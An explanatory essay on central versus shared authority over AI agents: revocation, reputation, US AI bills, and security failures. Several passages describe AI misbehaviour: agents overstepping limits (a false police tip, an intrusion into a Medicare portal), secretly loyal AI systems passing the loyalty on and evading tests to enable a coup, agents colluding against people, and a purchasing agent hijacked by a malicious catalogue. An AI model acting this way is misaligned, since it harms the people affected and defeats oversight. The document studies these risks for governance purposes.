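A system can keep a central issuer and make its mistakes public. Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue for websites to public logs, and major browsers reject certificates without proof of submission. A bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never asked for.

The logs are append-only, so the operator can add entries but can't alter or delete old ones without detection. The operator computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single "root" hash covers the whole log. Changing any entry would change the root. To prove that an entry is present, the operator supplies the hashes needed to compute the root from that entry. A log of *n* entries requires about log₂ *n* of these, or about 30 for a billion certificates. A similar proof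 shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's.

ANS applies the same method to agents and also logs revocations. An owner who received a false confirmation, as in the attack on SAGA's registry, could check the log and see that the revocation was missing. But the log can't make the authority carry out the revocation or undo orders that an impostor placed before anyone checked.

A dishonest operator might also show the supplier a log with a false entry and the furniture maker one without it. To catch this, people need to compare roots. Courtney and colleagues publish each root on a separate ledger that neither the authority nor the log's operator controls. They consider this the main protection when one company runs both the authority and the log, since that company could otherwise forge entries without any independent check.

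### Getting a revocation to everyone

Revoking an agent's credential is harder than granting it because the issuer has to reach every verifier, not just the agent. Revocation is extremely hard or even impossible if verifiers can check credentials entirely offline, according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026). Online checks solve that problem but slow down every transaction.

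A compromise is for the software that checks agents' requests to download the list of revocations at intervals. In a test reported in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), the software fetched updates every five seconds and began refusing revoked agents 2.6 seconds after revocation on average, and 5.2 at most. The software also needs a rule for when it can't reach the list. If it accepts requests anyway, an attacker can protect a revoked agent by cutting the connection. In this test it refused all requests once its last update expired, which is safer but lets an attacker who cuts the connection block agents that haven't been revoked.

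The issuer could instead send out each revocation immediately, but it may not know whether the message reached the systems that enforce it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, sent revocations to two receivers, each of which had to inform four gateways that control agents' access to tools. They then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still stored the revocation and reported success, and the sender saw no sign of trouble. Meanwhile, the disconnected gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. That proportion reflects how the researchers divided the calls and doesn't measure how often such failures happen.

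Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a live agent working on files and databases. When the revocation reached the gateways, they blocked all 31 later calls. When it reached the receiver but not the gateways, the gateways allowed 344 calls, and 145 changes went through. The researchers therefore count a revocation as complete only when every known gateway has confirmed it and a separate check finds no further changes.

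Short-lived credentials can cut off an agent without a message, because they expire unless the issuer renews them. With one-hour credentials, a compromised agent keeps its access for half an hour on average. Five-minute credentials cut that to two and a half minutes, but a million agents would then need about 3,300 renewals a second. Reid and colleagues add that frequent renewal is poorly suited to long-running agents. An agent can also do a lot of damage in five minutes, so *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, recommends limiting the number of operations each credential allows.

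| Method | Delay before verifiers refuse the agent | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credential | Up to its remaining lifetime | Only those able to renew it |
| Revocation list | Up to the interval between downloads, plus time to publish | The issuer; anyone who cuts off a verifier that accepts requests without a fresh list |
| Immediate notice | Seconds, if every link works | The issuer; anyone who breaks a link on the way |
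| Shared ledger | Time to reach a quorum, plus time for verifiers to read the result | Enough members to deny a quorum; anyone who cuts off a verifier that accepts old records |

Short-lived credentials also reduce the number of members needed to remove an agent. If five of the seven organisations must sign to revoke an agent, three compromised members can protect it by withholding their signatures. If the agent instead needs five signatures every hour to stay in the network, any three honest members can remove it by declining to sign, and attackers must control five members to keep it in. But three compromised members can then expel an honest agent by refusing to renew it, or shut down the whole network by refusing all renewals.

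Agents are harder to cut off when they delegate work. When the purchasing agent loses its authority, any agent that depends on it should lose its authority too. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a method in which each agent's credential lapses unless the agent above it keeps proving that it is active. But a freight-booking agent with two customers should stop only if both withdraw their authority. If both withdraw at the same time, a system that evaluates each revocation separately and then combines the results would leave the agent running, because each evaluation would treat the other customer's authority as still valid. *VERA* (2026) therefore requires simultaneous revocations to be evaluated together.

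### Reputation scores

Suppliers without an issuer they trust might judge an agent by its track record. ERC-8004 has a register where clients rate agents. Anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate it, but owners can get around this restriction by opening another wallet.

The register's built-in score is a plain average, and ratings can be almost any number. An attacker can therefore move an agent with *n* ratings from an average of *m* to a target *t* with a single rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 would help only a little, because an agent with ten ratings averaging 80 could still reach 90 with ten perfect ratings, which would cost about three cents in total on Base.

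Many existing ratings of agents look false. Xiong and colleagues traced where reviewers' wallets got their first money and flagged wallets that shared a source. They flagged 59% of reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, 74% on Ethereum and 91% on Base. A shared source doesn't prove a shared owner, since customers of one exchange could have the same source, but the largest groups also gave the same scores to long lists of agents. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings.

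Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating, requiring evidence of a real transaction and capping the influence of wallets funded from the same source. These steps would make cheating harder, but an attacker who supplies most of the ratings also controls the median, and can create real transactions by trading with itself. Tying each agent to a verified person or company would be a stronger defence, but it requires the trusted issuers that reputation was meant to replace.

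Even a score based on honest ratings reflects only past behaviour. The purchasing agent may have had years of good ratings before it read the attacker's catalogue, and its score would start to fall only after suppliers had received false orders.

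## What is the case for a central authority?

If the purchasing agent starts placing false orders, somebody has to act before its ratings fall. Supporters of central authority think one body would do this better than seven. That body could be an operator, which runs the network by issuing credentials, sending out updates and cutting agents off, or a regulator, which has legal power over operators but doesn't run anything itself. Sometimes a common standard, a set of rules that many separate parties follow, may be enough.

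There are five main arguments. Speed and simplicity favour an operator, while accountability and the need for a uniform minimum favour a regulator or a binding standard. The need to see the whole network calls for a central monitor, which doesn't have to control anything.

### Four bills in Congress

Current bills in the US Congress show what central powers might look like. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI (the most capable models). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth bill would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

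| Bill | Who tests the models | Central power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | In House committee; one sponsor is revising it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
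| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No testing scheme | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | In House committee |

None of these bills is law, and any that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. But President Trump can veto bills, and has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The details of FRONTIER below come from the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and may change in the revision.

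### Accountability

Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist No. 70* (1788) that a single president would be easier to hold accountable than an executive committee. Shared power, he wrote, tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because each member can blame the others. The argument depends on outsiders being able to find out who made a bad decision and then punish or replace that person.

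If a single operator expels an honest furniture maker from the register, the furniture maker knows whose records to demand and whom to sue. If five of the seven organisations sign the order instead, each can say it relied on the other four, and some may be in countries where a lawsuit is hopeless.

However, shared control can still show who made a decision. Five separately signed votes are better evidence than many companies keep of their internal decisions. A single operator may be easy to identify but impossible to replace, because a wronged customer can't go elsewhere once every supplier depends on one register. The argument is therefore stronger for a regulator that can fine or replace the operator than for the operator itself. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement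 from her office, that no industry gets to police itself. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which requires an identifiable developer for each agent but not a single operator for the network.

Regulators can avoid scrutiny too, because it is hard to hold them to rules that the public can't read. The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a framework for frontier models that the administration reportedly finalised in August but didn't publish, and argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

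Outside auditors would help if somebody also held them accountable. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would each have to hire a licensed auditor, and the government would revoke the licences of auditors whose work proved inadequate. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, expects competition to improve the auditors' methods. But auditors would also have a reason to please the developers who pay them. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and an auditor that had followed the rules would be protected even then. The main penalty for careless work would therefore be the loss of a licence.

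### Speed

Malicious instructions can spread through a network of agents before a committee can meet to respond. An operator that controls every agent's credentials could revoke thousands of them with one command, or send a patch to every device overnight. This works only if the operator notices the problem in time and its commands get through. Commands can fail to get through without anyone noticing, as happened in Liu, Yu and Zhang's test of revocations.

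Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would put a version of this argument into law. Companies would have to be able to stop their systems, and Homeland Security could order them to do so. According to Broadband Breakfast, a company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. But companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident, and officials would have to consult other departments before ordering a shutdown. An outbreak among agents could be over by then. A regulator is too slow to replace an operator that can act immediately, but it can make sure the operator has a working off switch and force the operator to use it.

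Defenders can also respond quickly without having power over everyone. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) points out that banks' software flags fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and proposes building similar defences into power grids, laboratories and other systems. A supplier's software could likewise refuse the purchasing agent's orders without waiting for an authority. If any three of the seven organisations can order a stop, automated systems at three of them could do so in seconds. Patches need more care because an update could be malicious.

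Short mandates can limit emergency powers without delaying their use. The FRONTIER Act would do this for models that pose an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident:

1. The Commerce Secretary serves the developer with a provisional order to suspend or restrict the model. The order takes effect immediately, and in the most urgent cases the developer gets no warning.
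2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.
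5. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

A developer could lose the use of a model for 45 days before a court considered whether the evidence justified the order, and for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so the first appeal goes to the office that made the decision. These are serious weaknesses, but a developer can recover from a wrongful suspension more easily than the public can recover from a catastrophe, and the restrictions end at set deadlines unless someone justifies continuing them.

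An emergency power may also come too late if officials can use it only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have ways to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

### Seeing the whole network

Some attacks consist of steps that each look harmless. For example, one agent creates an account on a company's payroll system, and an hour later another agent gives that account administrator rights. Both actions are part of the agents' jobs and within their permissions, but an attacker who has compromised both agents now controls the payroll.

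A monitor can catch this only if it sees both steps and can tell them apart from ordinary work. Suppose seven firms have equal shares of a network's activity, and each watches only its own share. If the two steps happen at random places, the chance that a single firm sees both is one in seven, or 14%. For an attack with three steps, the chance that one firm sees them all is one in 49, or 2%. A competent attacker would deliberately spread the steps across firms, so the real chances would be even lower. A monitor with everyone's records would have all the steps, but it might still miss the connection, because a thousand agents form nearly 500,000 pairs and most unusual combinations will be innocent.

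In *Securing the Swarm* (2026), the security consultant Sunil Gentyala recommends that each organisation keep a central inventory of all its running agents and record what they do. Software would check each request against the organisation's policies and end an agent's session if it detected something abnormal. This is a good argument for a central operator within one company, which already owns the agents and the records.

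Between companies, the case is for a central monitor with much less power. American banks have pooled warnings about cyberattacks since 1999 through an organisation called FS-ISAC, which can't close an account at any of them. A monitor for agents could work the same way. It would report a suspicious combination to the seven organisations, and five of them would decide whether to expel anyone. A false alarm would then take up some investigators' time but wouldn't disconnect an honest agent.

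The monitor would still hold a record of everyone's business. Companies already object to sharing less than that. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that an official at NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the audits and data-sharing rules in the draft that preceded FRONTIER could put trade secrets at risk. Auditors could check who looks at the records, and requiring the monitor to delete them after a month would limit how much a thief could take. An appeal would do little for a company whose secrets had already leaked.

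### A uniform minimum

The philosopher Nick Bostrom presents an extreme version of the case for universal rules in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make nuclear weapons from materials that anyone could get. Most people would never build one, but the few who did could destroy cities. The argument has three premises: a small group can cause a catastrophe, enough groups have this ability that some will use it, and nobody can reliably stop them beforehand. Bostrom concludes that a civilisation in this situation will almost certainly be devastated unless it changes the situation, for example through very effective policing and global governance. He presents this as a hypothesis about technologies that might appear, and acknowledges that the surveillance such policing could require might also help a tyrant.

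The same reasoning applies to less extreme dangers. Suppose 1,000 companies run agents that could cause a catastrophe, and 99% of the companies adopt a standard that removes the risk. If each of the other ten has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, even though almost every company has adopted the standard.

Competition makes voluntary adoption even harder. Sen. Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, argues in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that companies putting safety first risk falling behind those that don't.

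But the bills would leave out many of the parties this argument concerns. The FRONTIER Act covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The regulator could raise this threshold but not lower it, even if smaller models became dangerous. The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train, and it covers companies that offer them to others only if they earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. An emergency order under FRONTIER would extend to modified copies of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly acting with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

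Nouri sees no practical way to stop a determined person from turning an openly available model into a weapon, which is the main reason he wants better defences. If he is right, a regulator can reduce the number of dangerous parties but not to zero, so hospitals and power grids would need protection even under a strict regime.

The argument also supports less centralisation than some of its proponents want, because a minimum that binds everyone can be enforced by several authorities, and some can ask for more. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, wants a consistent national standard because differing state laws are costly for companies. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, although *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that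 the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. At a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Utah legislator Doug Fiefia replied that he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but that states should be free to try different approaches to problems such as fraud and deepfakes.

Fiefia's position fits the safety argument better. A ban on stricter state laws doesn't make the least careful company safer, and it extends a federal regulator's mistakes to every state, though it may save companies money. FRONTIER's July text would have barred states from adding their own duties on audits, incident reporting and risk transparency. Rep. Lori Trahan, who is revising the bill, now proposes to let stricter state laws stand.

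Auditors can check that companies meet a minimum standard, and appeals can correct a regulator that applies it wrongly. Short mandates are less suitable here because companies could wait for the rules to lapse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for testing before release is only as strong as the agency that does the testing. With only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The SAFE AI Act would use government testers, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

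### Simplicity

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) lists simplicity first among its principles for secure design. People notice most programming errors when something stops working, but an error that lets in an intruder can go unnoticed for years because ordinary users never try what an intruder would. Finding it requires inspecting the code, which is feasible only if the design is small.

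A single operator can run the register with a database, a signing key and a rule about who may use the key. The seven organisations also need a consensus protocol, with its proposals, votes, timers and locks. Experts have made mistakes in designing such protocols. Zyzzyva, a fast protocol for tolerating Byzantine faults, appeared in 2007, and ten years later a group that included two of its designers showed that it could approve conflicting decisions. Raft is simpler, but one published method for adding and removing its servers also had a flaw.

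Mathematical proof can rule out many of these errors, but it doesn't cover everything around the protocol. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, none of them in the protocols themselves. The bugs came from false assumptions about other components, such as the operating system, and from mistakes in the specifications and the verification tools.

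The best reply is another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. A mechanism that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because one accident or one dishonest person is not enough to defeat it. A simple register with one signing key is easy to inspect, but anyone who steals the key controls the register. Auditors can examine the operator's code and appeals can reverse its mistakes, but neither prevents the theft. Large operators' systems also aren't necessarily simple, since the software that manages a worldwide cloud service is far bigger than a consensus protocol.

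Shared control can also be simpler than it looks. If expulsions are permanent, the list of expelled agents only grows, and its order doesn't matter. Each of the seven organisations could sign an expulsion separately, and suppliers could accept any expulsion with five valid signatures, with no need for proposers, rounds or locks. The organisations would need a consensus protocol only for decisions where order matters, such as whether an agent's latest change of status was an expulsion or a readmission.

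## What is the case for shared authority?

If a single operator controls the register, a thief who steals its signing key controls the whole register, and the people who run the operator already have that power. These two dangers, capture and abuse, are the main security reasons for sharing authority. The other three arguments are that rivals would be more willing to join the network, decisions would better suit local circumstances, and members could rely on the rules staying the same. Most of these arguments fail if the parties that share authority aren't truly separate.

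### Capture

Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that the central authorities people turn to for safety are often the source of the risk. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, without giving more power to central authorities. The aim is protection that doesn't assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

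For a network of agents, the argument from capture has three premises. Members carry out the authority's orders automatically, an attacker needs only one break-in to issue those orders, and control of the network is valuable enough to attract attackers capable of that break-in. The last premise becomes more plausible as the network grows, because a state would spend far more to control a hundred million agents than to control a hundred.

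However, a large operator can afford better security than a trade association or a university. The table compares an operator with a 5% chance of being compromised to a group of seven organisations, five of which must sign each decision.

| Who decides | Chance that attackers can force a decision | Chance that they can block one |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, 5% risk | 5% | 5% |
| Seven separate organisations, 5% risk each | 0.0006% | 0.38% |
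| Seven separate organisations, 20% risk each | 0.47% | 15% |
| Seven organisations on four hosts, 5% risk per host | 0.26% | 5.5% |

Under shared authority, attackers are less than a tenth as likely to be able to force a decision through as under central control, even if each organisation is four times as likely to be compromised as the central operator. But they are about three times as likely to be able to block a decision.

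Hidden connections between members also weaken the protection. In the last row, three organisations rent servers from one cloud company, two rent from another, and two run their own. If attackers can get in only through the servers, an intruder at the first cloud company can block every decision. Blocking is then slightly more likely than with a single operator, even though there are seven members.

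### Insiders and AI-enabled coups

Defences against intruders don't stop misuse by people who already control the system. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines the extreme case, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize power over a country. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. If AI systems replaced these people, that check on power would disappear.

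Forethought describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could insist on military and government systems that obey one person. The leaders of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty. Or a small group could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to itself.

A secret loyalty could spread from an AI company to the armed forces. A chief executive might replace the company's engineers with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, until one passed the armed forces' security tests and was running military robots. The executive wouldn't need to control every robot to seize power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when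 they could keep other forces from intervening.

Forethought proposes sharing authority over military AI. No single person should command enough of it to stage a coup, large groups of weapons might need approval from several officials, and armed forces should buy from several suppliers. But if those suppliers all use one AI project's systems to design their robots, that project could plant the same loyalty in all the robots. The parties that share authority therefore also need to use separate tools.

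One reply is that a single national project could reduce racing between companies and better protect dangerous models from theft. Forethought accepts this, but would still avoid centralising development unless other risks make it necessary. Its coup scenarios also require AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking. An operator that only registers purchasing agents would have little power to stage a coup. The case for sharing authority is much stronger when an operator can update the software in a country's weapons, police systems and ministries.

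### Rivals

A Chinese manufacturer is unlikely to let an American company decide whether its factory robots may run, and an American manufacturer is just as unlikely to give a Chinese company that power. If both need a common network and neither can force the other to accept its controller, they must share control or do without the network.

Buterin applies this reasoning to AI itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed that the United States race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks this is risky and would rather limit everyone equally, for example with AI chips that run only while several international bodies keep signing their permission. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, objects similarly to OpenAI's call for American leadership. He argues that OpenAI is picking a side in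 an arms race, even though the technology reaches everyone within months no matter who leads.

But rivals sometimes accept a controller that one of them hosts. Businesses around the world use .com addresses, although an American company runs the registry, because the addresses are useful and abuse has seemed unlikely. The argument from rivalry is strongest where a hostile controller could do serious harm.

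Sharing control also gives each rival a way to protect its own side. Suppose two countries each appoint three of the seven organisations, and the seventh is neutral. One country's three members and the neutral one make only four, so every five-signature decision needs support from both countries. This may persuade them to join, but it also lets either government save its own dangerous agents from expulsion. By contrast, if an emergency stop needs only three signatures, either country can halt the other's agents by itself. If it needed four, that country would also need a signature from an organisation it didn't appoint.

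### Local knowledge

An order for £50,000 of timber might be a fraud or the start of a busy season, and the furniture maker can tell which far sooner than a distant operator. Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco, who wrote ARIA's programme thesis, want agents to use this sort of private knowledge directly. In one of their examples, a delivery vehicle's agent pays a small pollution fee to the agents of a street's residents. The residents and the driver can agree on a price, whereas a council would probably close the street to everyone or leave it open.

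The need for human review is a bigger obstacle to central control than computing power. If a million agents each make 100 requests a day, the total is about 1,200 a second, which a large operator's machines could handle. But if one request in a thousand needs ten minutes of a person's attention, the operator would need about 2,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. If each agent's owner reviewed its requests instead, an owner with one agent would review an average of one request every ten days. Owners can also act when a vehicle or machine has lost its connection to the central authority.

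A mistake by a central authority affects everyone who relies on that authority. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

But owners can't see an attack whose steps are spread across several firms, and they may not care about harm to others. The owner of a compromised agent may be the last to find out. The argument also gives little support to a committee, since seven organisations may know no more about the timber trade than one operator does. It supports letting owners set their agents' everyday permissions, while somebody else keeps the power to expel an agent from the whole network.

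### Commitment

Suppose a sawmill spends £100,000 connecting its sales system to a register. If a single operator controls the register, it could then raise fees, knowing that the sawmill would lose that investment by leaving. If changing the terms requires five signatures from organisations with different interests, the sawmill has more reason to expect the original terms to last. Buterin wants applications built on Ethereum to go further and pass a "walkaway test", which Roberts (2026) describes as continuing to run even if the original developers disappear.

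ARIA's Scaling Trust programme would let two agents make binding agreements without a platform between them:

1. Each agent turns its owner's wishes into a precise security policy, such as which data it may reveal.
2. The agents negotiate a policy that both owners can accept.
3. They choose or design a protocol that enforces it, using cryptography or secure chips.
4. Each agent reports back to its owner with evidence of what happened.

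A lender's agent could, for example, prove that it had deleted a customer's financial history after making a decision. ARIA plans to test such tools in competitions where some teams try only to make other agents break their security policies. It acknowledges that the newer cryptographic methods are still impractical for many uses. Secure chips are practical now but give weaker guarantees, and both parties have to trust the chip's maker.

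Direct agreements don't determine who can cut off a compromised agent. They may also create a new danger, because agents that can make binding promises to each other can form a cartel. ARIA's thesis itself warns that unaligned agents might use cryptography to collude against people.

A contract can also bind a single operator if a court can enforce it. Shared rules have an advantage when the members are under different legal systems, or when the operator is a government that could change the law. But the seven organisations might vote themselves higher fees, so they need different interests as well as different owners. Requiring five signatures also makes it harder to fix a rule that turns out to be dangerous.

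### Collusion and responsibility

Having several voters doesn't guarantee that they will check each other. Buterin criticised OpenAI's board after it tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. He wrote that the structure gave power to five unaccountable people who acted on secret information and wouldn't explain themselves until employees threatened to leave (Fortune, 2023). Seven organisations that meet in private could behave the same way. They could also agree to keep out a new competitor, even if nobody had hacked or bribed any of them.

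Open networks have a related weakness. Goertzel admits that the richest holders can capture a system that weights votes by stake. If decisions need two-thirds of the stake and three holders own 34% between them, they can block any decision, even if 10,000 other people own the rest. Counting the voters would make control look far more widely shared than it is.

Hamilton's worry that shared power hides responsibility is easier to address for agents' actions than for the group's own decisions. Buterin would make users liable first, because they decide what to do with an AI system. He would also hold liable the companies that offer or develop it, since some users are anonymous or couldn't pay for a catastrophe. The essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating an AI's actions as the actions of whoever deployed it. Under either approach, somebody would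 be liable for the purchasing agent's false orders, no matter who controlled the register.

If the organisations wrongly expel an honest agent, their founding agreement could make each of them liable for the full damage, so the agent's owner would need to sue only one. In an open network with anonymous voters, the owner may have nobody to sue.

### Shared control or copies for everyone

Spreading power over AI can also spread the ability to do harm, depending on what people share. Five organisations can jointly control a dangerous system without any of them having a copy, whereas publishing the system gives everyone a copy and removes the group's control.

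Goertzel wants to combine an open network with joint control. He is developing an AI framework called Hyperon, which would run on many ordinary computers connected by a blockchain. If it reaches human-level intelligence, governments will have no giant data centre to monitor and no practical way to enforce a pause. In his view, the choice would then be between different kinds of decentralised AI. Forethought expects development to become more concentrated, as rising costs leave fewer organisations able to build the most capable systems. If Forethought is right, Goertzel's case is much weaker.

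Goertzel also needs to stop someone from copying the network's intelligence and removing its safeguards. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, proposes to split up the component that chooses each step of the system's reasoning, much as a threshold signature splits a key:

1. Each machine holds a secret share of this component.
2. When an agent needs to know what to do next, enough machines compute the answer together.
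3. The agent receives only the next step. Riskier tasks need a larger and more varied group of machines.

Goertzel lists several ways to defeat the scheme. An attacker might train an imitation on the network's answers, recover the component from a carelessly written debugging log, or enrol enough fake members to form a group. A group with proper authority could still use the network to cause harm, and the protection would be weak at first.

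Biological weapons are the hardest case. Goertzel asks what would happen if a copy with a tenth of the network's intelligence were enough to design one. The network's lead over the copy would then help little, because nobody can recall a released virus. He replies that secrecy inside a large company might not prevent this either. That is a fair point, but it doesn't make open publication safe. Buterin, who also favours decentralisation, criticises versions of decentralised AI that neglect defence. Where attacking is easier than defending, he expects a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking permanent power by offering protection.

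Forethought proposes deciding who gets access to each capability according to how dangerous it is. People who protect critical systems would get powerful hacking tools before anyone else, several government bodies would oversee military research, and most help with strategy would be widely available. This would prevent any one group from having sole access, while still keeping some capabilities from the public.

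### Security, markets and liberty

The leading advocates of decentralisation also want things other than security, and most have some connection to the blockchain industry.

| Advocate | Security claim | Claim about markets or liberty | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | Agents can enforce agreements without a platform that sees everything | Cheaper deals, new markets and more privacy | Public agency; the programme's director co-founded Flashbots, an Ethereum software company |
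| Buterin | Strong defences reduce the need for a powerful protector | People should be free from domination and able to shape their own lives | Created Ethereum |
| Goertzel | Many participants can inspect and correct an open network | Everyone should own and benefit from advanced AI | Is building the network and its blockchain |

The financial interests behind shared authority are large. Ethereum had a market value of about $450 billion when 80,000 Hours interviewed Buterin, who says that work on d/acc would also make Ethereum more secure. Goertzel expects people who play a major part in creating his network to profit from it for a while. These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence about security that doesn't depend on the appeal of the wider vision, but they don't make the arguments wrong. Companies that want to be the central operator have interests of their own.

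ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025) predicts that better ways to establish trust between machines will create "trillion-pound" markets, but gives no calculation. Even if the prediction is right, a system that helps trade can still be easy to attack. ERC-8004's ratings, for example, are easy to fake.

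## How have central and shared security systems failed in practice?

Real failures of shared authority have rarely happened the way theory describes, with an attacker compromising enough members to form a quorum. In eight well-documented cases, four under central control and four under shared control, no attacker had to break into more than one organisation. In five of them, nobody broke into the controlling organisations, and the cause was a software mistake or an AI agent that went further than its developer intended.

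These eight cases can't show which arrangement fails more often. They are known because they went badly, so they aren't a random sample. All four shared cases concern cryptocurrency, where a thief can profit immediately and anyone can see how much is missing, whereas a register of agents would attract attackers with other aims. Successful prevention also leaves little record. A thief who stole four of the five keys needed might give up, and nobody would hear about it. The cases are better evidence of how each arrangement fails and how long people take to respond.

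| Case | What attackers had to break into | Who could respond | How long it took | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | One certificate authority | The authority; browser makers | 50 days from the first false certificate to revoking the one used in the attack | Private traffic of roughly 300,000 users; the company |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Nothing; a faulty update | CrowdStrike, then each computer's owner | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, ten days to recover almost fully | Use of over eight million computers |
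| False police tip, 2026 | Nothing; an AI agent's own action | Anthropic | 72 days to discover | Almost nothing |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Nothing; an AI agent was the intruder | OpenAI; the portal's operator | 84 days to notify the operator | Internal files and credentials |
| Ronin, 2022 | One company | The validators | Six days to notice | Over $600 million |
| Bybit, 2025 | One supplier | Nobody could reverse the theft | Noticed the same day | About $1.5 billion |
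| BNB Chain, 2022 | Nothing; a software flaw | The validators | About four hours to halt the network | Roughly $100 million |
| Sui, 2025 | Nothing; a software flaw | The validators | Just over two hours to start the freeze | About $60 million beyond the freeze's reach |

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed the break-in:

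1. On 17 June 2011 an intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers.
2. By 1 July the intruder had worked through the office network to the protected servers that issued certificates, and eventually compromised all eight.
3. On 10 July the intruder issued the first false certificates. Investigators later identified 531, including one that was valid for any google.com address.
4. On 19 July staff repaired a routine check that had stopped working, and it flagged certificates missing from the company's records. They revoked the ones they found, and by the end of the month they thought the incident was over.
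5. On 28 August a Gmail user posted a warning from the Chrome browser, which made extra checks on Google's certificates. DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate the next day.

By then, an attacker had used that certificate to impersonate Google for weeks. The attack reached 298,140 Internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, though the number of addresses only roughly indicates how many people were affected.

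The early revocations failed because DigiNotar didn't know which certificates to revoke. The intruder controlled the servers that held the company's logs and had tampered with the logs. On 1 September, DigiNotar switched its servers to confirming only certificates on a list of known valid ones, which cut off every false certificate, including any that nobody had found. A register of agents could work this way from the start, by listing the agents it has admitted instead of those it has expelled.

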